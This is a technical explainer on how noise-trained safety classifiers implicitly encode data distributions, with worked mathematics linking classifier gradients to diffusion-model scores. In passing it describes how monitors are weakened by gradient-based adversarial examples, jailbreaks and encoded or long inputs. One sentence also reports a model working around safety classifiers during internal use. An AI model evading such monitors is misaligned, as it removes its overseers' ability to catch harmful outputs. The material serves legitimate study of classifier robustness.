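# Robust safety classifiers as implicit generative models

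## Safety classifiers, noise and the score of a distribution

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states as harmful or harmless. Companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots and image generators, and a verdict of "harmful" can block a reply or send the request to a different model. Developers want the classifiers to be robust, meaning that they still give the right verdict when something disturbs the input. One kind of robustness is to random noise, and training for it also gives the classifier information about the distribution of its training data. In theory, the classifier's gradient with respect to its input is a difference between two of the quantities that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, use to produce pictures. In that sense the classifier is an implicit generative model, because it contains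 part of what is needed to generate examples even though nobody built it to do so.

Shieldstral, a filter from the French company Mistral, makes a convenient first example. An operator supplies a text, an image or both, together with a yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence. Underneath, Shieldstral is a small language model with 3 billion parameters, and like other language models it can compute a raw number, a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The filter uses only the logits for "yes" and "no". If these are a and b, then, according to the technical report *Shieldstral* (2026), the probability of harm is

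exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

and the filter flags the content when the result passes 0.5. With a = 2 and b = 0 the probability is 0.88. Only the difference a − b matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the fraction unchanged. That difference is the log odds of "harmful": the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. For a two-class filter, "the logit" usually means this one number. The same content can be acceptable on a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform, as Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out, so "harmful" always means harmful under some policy, which in this case sits in the question.

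### Three kinds of safety classifier

Image filters take pictures that users upload or that a generator has just made. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's filter, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes an image and a written policy. The default policies cover sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and violence and gore. The model derives a probability from the tokens "Yes" and "No" much as Shieldstral does, with two added constants that adjust how confident the result is, and operators choose their own threshold. Images are the easy case for the theory because pixels are numbers, so one can add a little noise to them or calculate how the filter's output changes when a pixel's value increases slightly.

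Text classifiers take prompts, replies, or both together as input. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the largest of these as the harmfulness of a reply. A classifier that sees only the reply can miss harmful content, because a user can tell the main model to write in code words that look innocent without the instruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a classifier from Anthropic that evaluates the reply in the context of its prompt while the main model is still writing.

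An activation probe works on neither words nor pixels. As a language model processes a text it computes, at every layer and for every token, a long list of numbers called an activation, and the probe is a small classifier that takes such lists as its input. The one in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses the 4,096 numbers that the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B produces at its final layer for the last token of the prompt. In the simplest design, a linear probe, each number has a learned weight, and the weighted sum plus a constant is the logit of "harmful". Probes are cheap because the main model has computed the activations anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put the cost at about 0.1% of the main model's computation, against 25% for a large separate classifier. (The probe figure is illustrative; the real one depends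 on details that Anthropic keeps confidential.)

Large developers now combine these tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes against cyberattack requests into the public versions of Gemini. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the diverted requests were harmless. A safety classifier that watches a running system and can flag or block exchanges is called a monitor. A model, as well as a user, may try to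 get past a monitor. Anthropic has caught rare cases of a later model, Mythos 5.1, working around safety classifiers during internal use.

### Posterior, density and score

The probability of harm that a filter outputs is an estimate of a posterior, the probability of a label given the input. Shieldstral and the Gemini probes were both trained with cross-entropy loss. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The average loss is lowest when the output equals the true posterior, so a flexible enough network with enough data should end up close to that posterior.

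Bayes' rule connects the posterior to the data. For an input x,

p(harmful | x) = p(x | harmful) × p(harmful) / p(x),

where p(harmful) is the share of harmful inputs overall and p(x | harmful) measures how common x is among them. Dividing by the same expression for "harmless" removes p(x) and gives the odds. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred is harmful, and that a certain prompt is 50 times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. The odds are 50 × 1/99, or about 0.5, and the posterior is 34%. In a training set with equal halves, such as the roughly 70,000 prompts behind Anthropic's early probes, the same prompt would have odds of 50 to 1 and a posterior of 98%. Changing the mix of classes shifts the logit by a constant, here 4.6, which is the same for every input. That is a good reason to set thresholds on realistic traffic. But the constant drops out as soon as one looks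 at how the logit changes from an input to its neighbour.

For continuous data such as pixels and activations, p(x | harmful) is a density, the probability per unit of volume around x. It describes the harmful examples in the training data, which may not resemble harmful content in real use. Language models generated all of those 70,000 prompts from a written set of rules. Of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training samples, 4.4 million come from safe texts that a language model rewrote to break one policy but not a closely related one. A classifier that learns the distribution of such data also learns the writing style of the models that produced it.

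Densities in many dimensions are hard to compute. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write a density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where E(x), the energy, is low for plausible inputs and Z is whatever constant makes the total probability equal 1. Finding Z means adding up exp(−E(x)) over every possible input, which for images is hopeless. The score gets round this. It is the gradient of the logarithm of the density with respect to the input, an arrow that points towards more probable inputs. Since log Z is the same everywhere, it vanishes from the gradient, and what remains is minus the gradient of the energy. For a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 5, the score at x is −x/5, so at x = 10 it is −2 and points back towards the centre. (Vendors often call a filter's output a "safety score", which is an unrelated use of the word.) A class-conditional score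 is the score of one class's distribution, for example that of the harmful inputs alone.

### Noise, denoisers and Tweedie's formula

Adding Gaussian noise to an input means adding to each of its numbers a separate random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and some chosen variance. A denoiser is a function that takes the noisy result and estimates the clean input. Many clean inputs could lie behind the same noisy one, and the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all of them, each weighted by its probability given the noisy input. Tweedie's formula ties this best estimate to the score of the noisy data:

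score = (best estimate of the clean input − noisy input) / noise variance.

*Variational Flow Models* (2024) proves the formula in a few lines, using little beyond Bayes' rule. The density of noisy data at a noisy input y is an average of bell curves, one centred on each clean input x and weighted by how common x is. The logarithm of a single bell curve has gradient (x − y) / variance at y, which points from y towards x. Differentiating the logarithm of the whole average gives a weighted average of these gradients, where the weight on each is, by Bayes' rule, the probability that x was the clean input behind y. Averaging x with the same weights gives the best estimate of the clean input, and the formula follows.

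A one-dimensional example can be used to check the formula. Suppose the clean data are numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 4. The noisy numbers then follow a bell curve with variance 5, whose score at 10 is −2, as above. The clean numbers contribute a fifth of that variance, so the best estimate of the clean number behind a noisy 10 is a fifth of 10, or 2. The formula gives the same score, (2 − 10) / 4 = −2.

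Statisticians have mostly used the formula to estimate clean values from the density of noisy ones. *Tweedie Calculus* (2026) stresses that this works without recovering the distribution of the clean values. Generative modelling uses the formula in reverse, training a network to remove noise added to clean examples and then calculating the score from its output, without computing a density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that this score belongs to the noisy distribution, which is nearly the same as the clean one when the noise is small. Heavy noise blurs the separate peaks of the density, so the score points mostly towards the overall average. But adding some noise helps because images occupy a thin region of the space of all pixel combinations, called the data manifold, and the clean data may have no well-defined score outside it. Gaussian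 noise spreads probability everywhere, so the score exists at every point.

A diffusion model generates data by following these arrows. During training, its developers add noise to real images at many levels, from barely visible to overwhelming, and a single network learns the score at every level. Generation starts from pure noise. In the early version that Lai and colleagues describe, each step moves the image a short way along the score and then adds a little fresh randomness, so that the results vary instead of all climbing to the nearest peak. After several steps, the procedure repeats at the next lower noise level. The image gets its coarse structure at high noise levels and its fine detail at low ones. Using only a low level would work poorly because training examples are scarce in the gaps between clusters of images, which makes the learned score unreliable there. Generation often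 takes hundreds or thousands of passes through the network.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Robustness can mean that a classifier is stable under random noise, stable under worst-case small perturbations, or accurate on new kinds of input. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others.

A classifier is stable under random noise if adding Gaussian noise to the input seldom changes its verdict. Developers can train for this stability by adding noise to the training examples, or obtain it after training through randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, that verdict provably stays the same under any change to the input below a certain size.

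Worst-case stability is harder to achieve because an attacker chooses the disturbance to cause a mistake. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Attackers commonly find the alteration by following the input gradient, which shows which small changes affect the classifier's output most. The usual defense is adversarial training. For each training input, an algorithm searches for the perturbation within a fixed limit that causes the most error, and the classifier then trains on the perturbed input with its correct label.

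An attack can move a classifier's output much further than random noise of the same size, and the gap grows with the number of dimensions. In a linear probe on 4,096 activations, most random noise cancels in the weighted sum, whereas an attacker would align the whole perturbation with the weights. At equal length, the attacker's perturbation moves the logit 64 times (the square root of 4,096) as far as noise typically does. A user controls only the text, not the activations, and so could probably never exploit the whole gap. Still, a test with random noise is weak evidence of how a probe would respond to an attack.

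New kinds of input pose a different problem because they may be far from every training example. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. According to the model card for Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, encoded or transliterated text and very long documents can make the filter less reliable. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, are both adversarial and unfamiliar, and they may change every word of a request. Kramár's team improved results on long prompts with better probe designs, but these did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

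The theory of noise-trained classifiers assumes random noise, but deployed filters also face attackers and unfamiliar inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a classifier that has learned the distribution of its data is harder to fool, and most of those so far have used images. Learning the distribution could also make the classifier easier to invert, so that someone with access could recover typical harmful inputs or even training examples. Robust training may also introduce failures that an ordinary classifier would not have.

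## What a classifier trained on noisy inputs learns

To train a classifier on noisy inputs, the training program adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each labelled example x, and the classifier predicts the original label from the noisy version y. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the ideal output is still a posterior, but it is now p(c | y), the probability of class c given the noisy input. This posterior is less confident than the one for clean inputs. Under heavy noise, a picture of a knife can look much like a picture of a pen, and the best predicted probability for each class is then close to that class's share of the training set.

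### The gradient as a difference of scores

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

log p(c | y) = log p(y | c) + log p(c) − log p(y).

The next step is to take the gradient with respect to y, written ∇. The share of the class, p(c), is the same for every input, so it contributes nothing:

∇ log p(c | y) = ∇ log p(y | c) − ∇ log p(y).

On the right stand the class-conditional score and the score of all the noisy data together. So the input gradient of an ideal classifier is a difference of two scores. Up to this point the noise has done little work, since the same algebra holds for any densities smooth enough to differentiate. (Text has no small changes to differentiate over, and needs a discrete version.) Gaussian noise adds a second way of writing the result. By Tweedie's formula, each score equals a best estimate of the clean input, minus y, divided by σ². Subtracting one from the other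 removes y:

∇ log p(c | y) = (D(y, c) − D(y)) / σ².

Here D(y) is the best denoiser for the noisy data as a whole, and D(y, c) is the best denoiser that also receives the class label c.

Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, derived this formula for a network that both classifies and denoises, and used it to interpret adversarial attacks. In their interpretation, the gradient that an attacker follows consists of the details that a denoiser can restore only when given the label. Suppose a noisy photograph could show either a husky or a wolf. The label determines what the muzzle and eyes should look like, and small changes to those pixels move the classifier's output most.

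A safety filter usually has two classes, and its logit is log p(harmful | y) − log p(harmless | y). Applying the identity to each term and subtracting makes the overall score cancel:

∇ logit = harmful score − harmless score.

Equivalently, ∇ logit is the difference between the denoiser for harmful data and the denoiser for harmless data (harmful minus harmless), divided by the noise variance. The gradient of log p(harmful | y) points in the same direction but is shorter, because it equals ∇ logit multiplied by the probability of "harmless". When the classifier already rates an input as almost certainly harmful, the log probability is therefore nearly flat, while the logit can still be steep.

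### A one-dimensional filter

A case with a single number as input can be worked out completely. Let harmful inputs follow a bell curve with mean +1 and variance 1, and harmless inputs a bell curve with mean −1 and variance 1, in equal shares. Adding noise of variance 1 raises both variances to 2. The logit of the ideal filter at a noisy input y is then

−(y − 1)²/4 + (y + 1)²/4 = y.

The logit is the input itself, and its slope is 1 everywhere.

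At y = 10, the harmful score is −(10 − 1)/2 = −4.5 and the harmless score is −(10 + 1)/2 = −5.5. Their difference is 1, as the identity requires. The denoisers give the same difference. The best estimate of the clean number is halfway between 1 and 10, or 5.5, if the input is harmful, and 4.5 if it is harmless. Dividing the difference between these estimates by the noise variance, which is 1, gives 1.

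Both scores are large and negative because 10 is far from all the data. The density of noisy harmful inputs there is less than two billionths of its peak. Both scores point back towards the data, the harmless one slightly more strongly. Subtracting the harmless score from the harmful one cancels the part they share and leaves a slope of +1, which points further out. The filter gives a 99.995% probability of harm at this point. Someone who tried to generate a typical harmful input by climbing the logit would keep moving right forever as the probability approached 100%, whereas following the harmful score would lead them to 1, where harmful inputs are most common.

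All linear activation probes behave like this filter. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the list of weights, both in the middle of its training data and at activations that the main model never produces. A deep network's gradient can vary with its input and hold much more information, but the subtraction still applies to it.

### What the posterior leaves out

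Multiplying both class densities by the same function of the input, then rescaling each to integrate to 1, can change the data greatly but barely changes the posterior. The function cancels in Bayes' rule, and the rescaling adds at most a constant to the logit. In the example, if both bell curves were cut off at −3 and +3, the ideal logit between those limits would still be y. Inputs outside them would never occur, so the training loss would not penalize the filter for using the same formula there.

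Gaussian noise cannot produce a sharp edge, but it allows equally awkward cases. If the noisy harmful inputs had mean +10 and the noisy harmless ones mean −10, both with variance 20, the ideal logit would be 2 × 10 × y / 20, which is again y. An input of 10 is almost impossible in the first dataset, but in this second one it is the most typical harmful input, and the harmful score there is zero. The same filter is ideal for both datasets, so even a complete examination of the filter could not reveal which one it came from.

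In classifier guidance, a diffusion model trained without labels supplies the missing overall score, and a noise-trained classifier steers it towards a chosen class. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) explains that the overall score plus the gradient of log p(c | y) equals the class-conditional score, so the two models can together generate examples of one class without a separate diffusion model for it. In the example at y = 10, the overall score is −4.50005 and the gradient is 0.00005, so nearly all the information about where harmful inputs lie comes from the diffusion model.

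### The free function in the logits

Classifiers with many classes produce one logit per class, as do filters like Shieldstral that compare the logits of "yes" and "no". Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function of the input to all the logits leaves the probabilities, and therefore the predictions and the loss, unchanged. Such an addition can give an individual logit any gradient. Training fixes only the differences between logits, and the identity above concerns such differences.

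The distinction matters because many researchers read more into logits than differences. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) proposed treating the logit f_c(x) as the logarithm of the joint density of input x and class c, up to a constant. Summing over the classes then gives an energy for the input alone:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x)),

where the sum runs over all classes. The quantity after the minus sign is known as the log-sum-exp of the logits. If this reading were correct, any classifier would come with a free estimate of how probable each input is, and a monitor could use it to flag unfamiliar ones.

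Cross-entropy training does not make it correct to read a classifier's logits as unnormalised log joint densities. Dai and Du trace the difference to normalisation. A model of the joint density divides exp(f_c(x)) by a single constant for all inputs and classes, whereas a classifier divides it by its sum over the classes, which varies with the input. Any factor that depends only on the input appears in both exp(f_c(x)) and that sum, so it cancels. For Shieldstral, logits of 102 and 100 give the same probability of harm as the earlier 2 and 0, but the log-sum-exp is 102.13 instead of 2.13. The implied densities therefore differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* acknowledges this extra freedom and uses it by training a network to fit the energy as well as the labels.

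Others have applied the formula to classifiers without that additional training. *ETran* (2023), a method for estimating how well a trained model will transfer to new data, uses the energy instead of the classifier's highest predicted probability because it treats the energy as tracking the density of the inputs. *ETran* is right that the predicted probability does not measure how common an input is, but the energy is not guaranteed to measure this either. Adding a function g(x) to all the logits lowers the energy by g(x) without changing the predicted probabilities.

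In real networks, g is not chosen at random. The architecture and training procedure favour some functions over others, and the favoured ones might happen to follow the density. There is some evidence that g has structure. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that changing an image's brightness shifts a robust classifier's logits. Training puts no pressure on the network to do this, so the paper attributes the pattern to a built-in tendency of the training procedure. But this result is about brightness rather than probability, so whether a given network's energy follows the density still has to be measured.

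Srinivas and Fleuret made a measurement of this kind on an 18-layer ResNet, a standard image network, which they trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They read the logit of an image's class as the log density of that class, again up to an unknown constant. The constant cancels when one compares two inputs, so they added Gaussian noise to each image and calculated how much the implied density changed. Photographs covered in random noise are far rarer than clean ones, so a good density model would show a steep fall. But the ordinary network's implied density was higher, on average, for the noisy images than for the real ones.

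Srinivas and Fleuret then retrained the network with extra terms in the loss. One of them, score matching, pushes the gradient of the class logit towards the true class-conditional score. With this term, the implied density described the data much better over a wider range of noise. A term designed to do the opposite made the problem worse. The researchers also generated images by gradient ascent on each network's logits from random starting points. An independent classifier assigned the intended class to 59% of the ordinary network's images, 73% of those from the score-matched network and 16% of those from the network trained the opposite way. None of the images looked realistic.

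Across these changes, accuracy on real photographs stayed between 72% and 78%, so accuracy is a poor guide to the density implied by the logits. The ordinary network was the most accurate. A third variant, which only penalised large gradients, had 77% accuracy and did best on the generated images, at 80%, although its loss did not involve a density. Srinivas and Fleuret found this surprising and did not explain it.

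The experiment does not contradict the identity. It used single logits, which include the arbitrary function, and the network had not been trained on noisy images. Training on noisy images would not have removed the arbitrary function, because that function cancels from the posterior for both noisy and clean data.

### Recovering a density from a ratio

A filter's odds are a ratio of two densities, so if we knew one density, we could use the odds to find the other. Density-ratio estimation uses this principle to learn an unknown distribution. One draws samples from a second distribution whose density is known, trains a classifier to tell them apart from samples of the unknown distribution, and multiplies the classifier's odds by the known density. Scientists use classifiers similarly to compare observations with reference samples. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction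 with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) describes the standard method, including how to correct the odds when the two sets of samples differ in size. It also lists several checks on the learned ratios, such as whether they are calibrated and whether they stay stable across several trained networks.

In the one-dimensional filter, we can recover the harmful score if we know the density of the reference class. If we replace the harmless class with pure noise of mean 0 and variance 1, the slope of the new logit at 10 is 5.5. The score of the noise at that point is −10, which we can calculate from a formula without any data. Adding the two gives the harmful score, −4.5. We can't do this with an ordinary safety filter, because nobody has a formula for the density of harmless prompts or pictures. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a classifier that learns to distinguish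 real images from generated ones, has a similar limitation. Dai and Du note that its ideal logit is also a log density ratio, and that one cannot extract an energy from it without the generator's density.

*Classification Diffusion Models* (Yadin, Elata and Michaeli, 2024) explains why comparing images directly with pure noise works badly. Photographs and noise are so easy to tell apart that a classifier reaches almost perfect accuracy while learning almost nothing about photographs. Its errors are then so small that its weights practically stop changing. Researchers call this the density-chasm problem. An earlier method used a series of intermediate distributions, each a little noisier than the last, and trained a separate classifier to estimate the density ratio between each neighbouring pair. Multiplying all these ratios should give the ratio between images and noise. The method worked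 for handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each classifier had trained only on its own pair of distributions but had to judge inputs from the whole series, and small errors accumulated in the product.

Yadin and colleagues replaced the chain with one classifier that predicts how much noise an image contains. They number the noise levels from 0, for clean images, to T + 1, for pure noise. Each level has less of the image and more noise than the one before, and at the last level every pixel follows exactly a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their central theorem is that the gradient of the ideal classifier gives the best denoiser at every level, and therefore the full score.

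The proof is short. Write q_t(y) for the density of images at level t, q(y) for the density of all levels mixed together, P(t) for the share of level t in training, and P(t | y) for the output of the ideal classifier. Bayes' rule gives

q_t(y) = P(t | y) q(y) / P(t),

and the same formula holds for the last level, T + 1. Dividing one equation by the other eliminates q(y), which is the part that no classifier can supply:

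q_t(y) / q_{T+1}(y) = [P(t | y) / P(T+1 | y)] × [P(T+1) / P(t)].

The final bracket is a constant. Taking logarithms and gradients leaves the score at level t on one side, along with the score of pure noise, and the latter is simply −y. So

∇ log q_t(y) = ∇ log P(t | y) − ∇ log P(T+1 | y) − y,

and Tweedie's formula converts this score into the denoiser. The step before the gradient is useful too. It gives the density itself, because q_{T+1}(y) has an explicit formula, and one pass through the network is enough to compute it.

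This result does not apply to a safety filter trained on noisy inputs, because the filter predicts a different label. In principle, a developer could add pure noise as a third class, and the same algebra would then give the harmful and harmless scores separately. The density chasm would also be a problem for this three-class filter.

### Why cross-entropy alone failed

Cross-entropy is in theory enough to train a noise-level classifier, but in practice Yadin and colleagues had to add a second loss. This loss uses the gradient formula to turn the classifier into a denoiser and penalises its denoising errors. They compared three versions on CIFAR-10. The table gives image quality as the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images, and fit to the data as the average number of bits the model needs per pixel value. Lower values are better for both.

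| Training loss | Correct noise level | Denoising error | Image quality | Fit to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.0% | 0.225 | 329 | 8.27 |
| Denoising | 0% | 0.028 | 7.65 | 9.32 |
| Both | 8.3% | 0.028 | 7.56 | 3.38 |

The accuracies are low, but the classifier had to choose among about a thousand noise levels, and neighbouring levels are nearly identical. The difficulty of this task keeps the classifier out of the density chasm. The version trained with cross-entropy alone was almost as accurate as the version trained with both losses, and its cross-entropy on test images was nearly as low (4.49 against 4.37), but the images it generated were useless.

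The problem was in outputs that hardly affect the loss. For a lightly noisy image, the classifier trained on cross-entropy gave sensible probabilities to the true noise level and its neighbours, but its logits for distant levels were much too high and did not fall steadily with distance. Predicting a probability of one in a million instead of one in a billion barely changes the cross-entropy. However, the formula for the score always uses the output for pure noise, which is the most distant level from a lightly noisy image. Consistent with this explanation, the same classifier removed heavy noise better than light noise. The denoising loss corrects the distant outputs because it penalizes errors in the gradient, which depends on them.

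The denoising loss alone is not enough either, because adding a different constant to the classifier's output at each noise level does not change the gradient. A network trained only on that loss denoises well but cannot identify the noise level or compute a density. A network trained on both losses generated images about as good as those of a standard diffusion model with nearly the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 steps each, they scored 4.74 and 4.77 respectively. The classifier needs more computation, because every denoising step requires a backward pass to obtain the gradient.

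Later work shows more precisely what each of the two losses contributes. In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) trained a network to output an energy at each noise level and to classify noise levels by comparing energies, without fixing the density of any level in advance. Cross-entropy then has many equally good solutions, because multiplying the densities of all levels by the same suitable function of the input gives the same classifier. The safety filter has the same ambiguity. OuYang and colleagues prove that adding a denoising loss leaves the true densities as the only solution.

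A denoiser learns little about the relative sizes of well-separated clusters. If the data form two such clusters, the score near each one depends almost entirely on that cluster's shape, and it barely changes when the split goes from 50–50 to 80–20. A classification loss does respond to the split. In a test with 40 clusters in 128 dimensions, a network trained with the classification loss and one trained on denoising alone learned about equally accurate scores. But the classification loss was 4.4 for the first network and 384 for the second, which had the energies badly wrong. A set of harmful prompts probably has clusters too, such as fraud and weapons, and even a perfect score would contain little information about which is more common.

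Conversely, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) show in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Noise Classifier* that an ideal denoiser determines an ideal classifier of noise levels. They use a formula that gives the log density of an input from the denoiser's average error on it, added up over all noise levels. Comparing an input's densities at two noise levels then gives the odds between those levels. Ordinary diffusion training trains the denoiser for a given level only on inputs with that much noise, but the classification task also requires it to be accurate on inputs with more or less noise. Training on the classification task improved the images that their diffusion models generated.

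### Conditions on the identity

The identity holds for an ideal classifier, but a real classifier's predictions can be nearly ideal while its gradient is wrong. Sahu and colleagues built a 50-dimensional example in which the true probability of a class varies smoothly between 20% and 80%, then added a fine ripple to the classifier's output over part of that range. When they reduced the ripple's height and wavelength by a factor of 100 each, the excess of the cross-entropy over its minimum fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002. The gradient error did not fall, because the ripple was just as steep. When the height shrank more slowly than the wavelength, the excess still fell about tenfold, while the squared gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

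Smoothness rules such cases out. Sahu and colleagues prove that if the data are bounded and the classifier's first and second derivatives obey the same kind of limits as those of the true posterior, then a small excess loss guarantees an accurate gradient. For an excess of ε², the mean squared error of the gradient is at most about dε/σ², where d is the number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors and the share of the class. Cutting the excess loss a hundredfold therefore reduces the bound only tenfold, and the paper shows that no better rate is possible in general. It also warns that typical deep networks may not meet some of the conditions. *DiffRatio* (2025), which uses classifiers to train single-step image generators, likewise treats accurate log odds and accurate gradients as separate properties that need separate arguments.

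The identity also applies to a specific noise level. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of the ideal logit is 2/(1 + σ²), which is 2 without noise, 1 at a noise variance of 1, and 0.2 at a variance of 9. Each slope is correct for data with that amount of noise. If training mixes several noise levels without giving the classifier the level as an input, the gradient is still a difference of scores, but the scores are those of the mixture, and dividing a difference of denoisers by a single variance no longer gives the gradient.

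*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) examined classifiers that had not been trained on noisy inputs. On such inputs, the classifiers lost accuracy, and their gradients became too unstable to guide a diffusion model. Denoising the inputs before classifying them restored much of the accuracy and made the gradients steadier, though still less steady than those of a classifier trained on noise. Denoising also took far more memory.

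Conversely, a filter trained only on noisy images may well receive clean ones in use. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each nearly always moves the image a distance of about 14 (0.25 times the square root of 3,072). The training examples therefore lie in a thin shell around each clean image, with almost none near the image itself. The ideal classifier has a well-defined gradient at the clean image, but a trained network was not trained directly at that point. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it runs the classifier only on noisy copies.

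Making the noise so small that noisy and clean inputs are practically the same does not always avoid these problems. Both denoisers then return almost exactly their input, so the identity involves dividing a tiny difference by a tiny variance, and whether the result converges depends on the data. With overlapping bell curves it does, and the slope in the example approaches 2. If instead every clean harmful input is exactly +1 and every clean harmless input is exactly −1, the ideal slope is 2/σ², which is 2 at a variance of 1, 200 at a variance of 0.01, and grows without limit as the noise disappears. Images are closer to this second case, because the parts of the data manifold that belong to different classes may not touch. *DiffRatio* notes that the ratio of densities then exists at every noise level above zero, but not necessarily at zero.

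Thiry and Guth connect this instability to adversarial robustness. For gradients to be small at low noise, the denoiser must mostly ignore its label when the label conflicts with the picture. If a slightly noisy photograph plainly shows a pen, a denoiser given the label "knife" should still return a pen. In the two-point example, the best denoiser instead returns +1 when given the label "harmful", even if the input is −1, and the gradient grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

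## Why robust training aligns a classifier's gradients with the data

An input gradient has one number for every pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. For an ordinary image classifier, the picture looks like static. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks instead follow edges and other features that a person would use to recognise the object. They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, and displayed the gradients of the loss with only rescaling and clipping. They also changed images along the gradients, going far beyond the perturbation limit used in training. The changed images came to look like members of another class when the network was robust, but like noisy copies of the original when it was ordinary.

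Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. In adversarially trained face classifiers, they trace the eyes, nose and mouth. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) suggests this may be why attackers can invert these classifiers more easily. Tsipras and colleagues attributed the alignment to the perturbations used in training, which are too small for people to notice. A network that learns to ignore them responds to images more like people do.

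The effect also occurs without adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) applied randomized smoothing to a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise. They changed images step by step toward a target class, at each step averaging the gradient of that class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the image, and limited the total change to about a tenth of the brightness range per pixel. The resulting images resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence. A synthetic solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. With weak noise, features of the class were scattered across the image, while strong noise tended to produce a single object. Kaur and colleagues wrote that the cause of the effect was unclear.

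The difference-of-scores identity accounts for part of their result, because the network had trained on noisy images. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) also derives a gradient-alignment objective from how the loss on noisy data changes with the noise level. But the identity does not cover adversarial training, or gradient penalties, which add the size of the input gradient to the loss and have a similar effect. It also does not establish whether aligned gradients alone can make a classifier robust, a question Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*

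### Directions along and away from the data

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that covers all these training methods. It proposes that robust training removes a classifier's sensitivity to changes that lead away from the data manifold. The remaining gradient then runs along the manifold and looks like a plausible change to the image.

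Near any one image, the manifold is nearly flat, and the directions that stay on it form its tangent space. If a dog turns its head slightly or the light dims, the image changes in one of these directions. A perturbation is on-manifold if it lies in the tangent space and off-manifold if it is perpendicular to that space. Any perturbation is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, and so is the gradient. Random static is almost entirely off-manifold.

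Let f be one output of the classifier, u random Gaussian noise, and u_off the off-manifold part of that noise. Srinivas and colleagues measure relative sensitivity off the manifold as

average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

For the gradient, they use the off-manifold share of its squared length:

‖∇_off f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖².

Their first theorem is that these two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. Small noise changes the output by the product of the gradient and the noise, and the average square of that product is the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. The same holds for the off-manifold parts, so the variance cancels from the ratio. Suppose images had only two pixels and all real images lay on a horizontal line. A gradient of 3 along the line and 1 away from it has a squared length of 10, of which the off-manifold part contributes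 1. With noise of variance 0.01, the average squared change in the output is about 0.1, and the off-manifold part of the noise alone would make it 0.01, so both ratios are one tenth.

A classifier's gradients lie along the data manifold exactly when the classifier is relatively insensitive to small changes off the manifold. With larger noise, this equivalence depends on how sharply the manifold curves. Because the theorem connects two descriptions of the same property, it does not explain why a trained network would have that property.

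### The part of an image that carries the label

The ideal classifier is a natural standard for real networks, but like the score, it is undefined off the manifold unless noise is added, so Srinivas and colleagues use slightly perturbed data. In the denoiser form of the identity, the ideal gradient points along the difference between two denoiser outputs, each of which is an average of clean inputs. If all clean inputs lie in a flat subspace, so do their averages, and the gradient runs exactly along that subspace. On a curved manifold this is only approximately true, and it can fail when the classes are far apart. In the earlier example with one point per class, the manifold has no tangent directions, but the ideal gradient still points from one class to the other.

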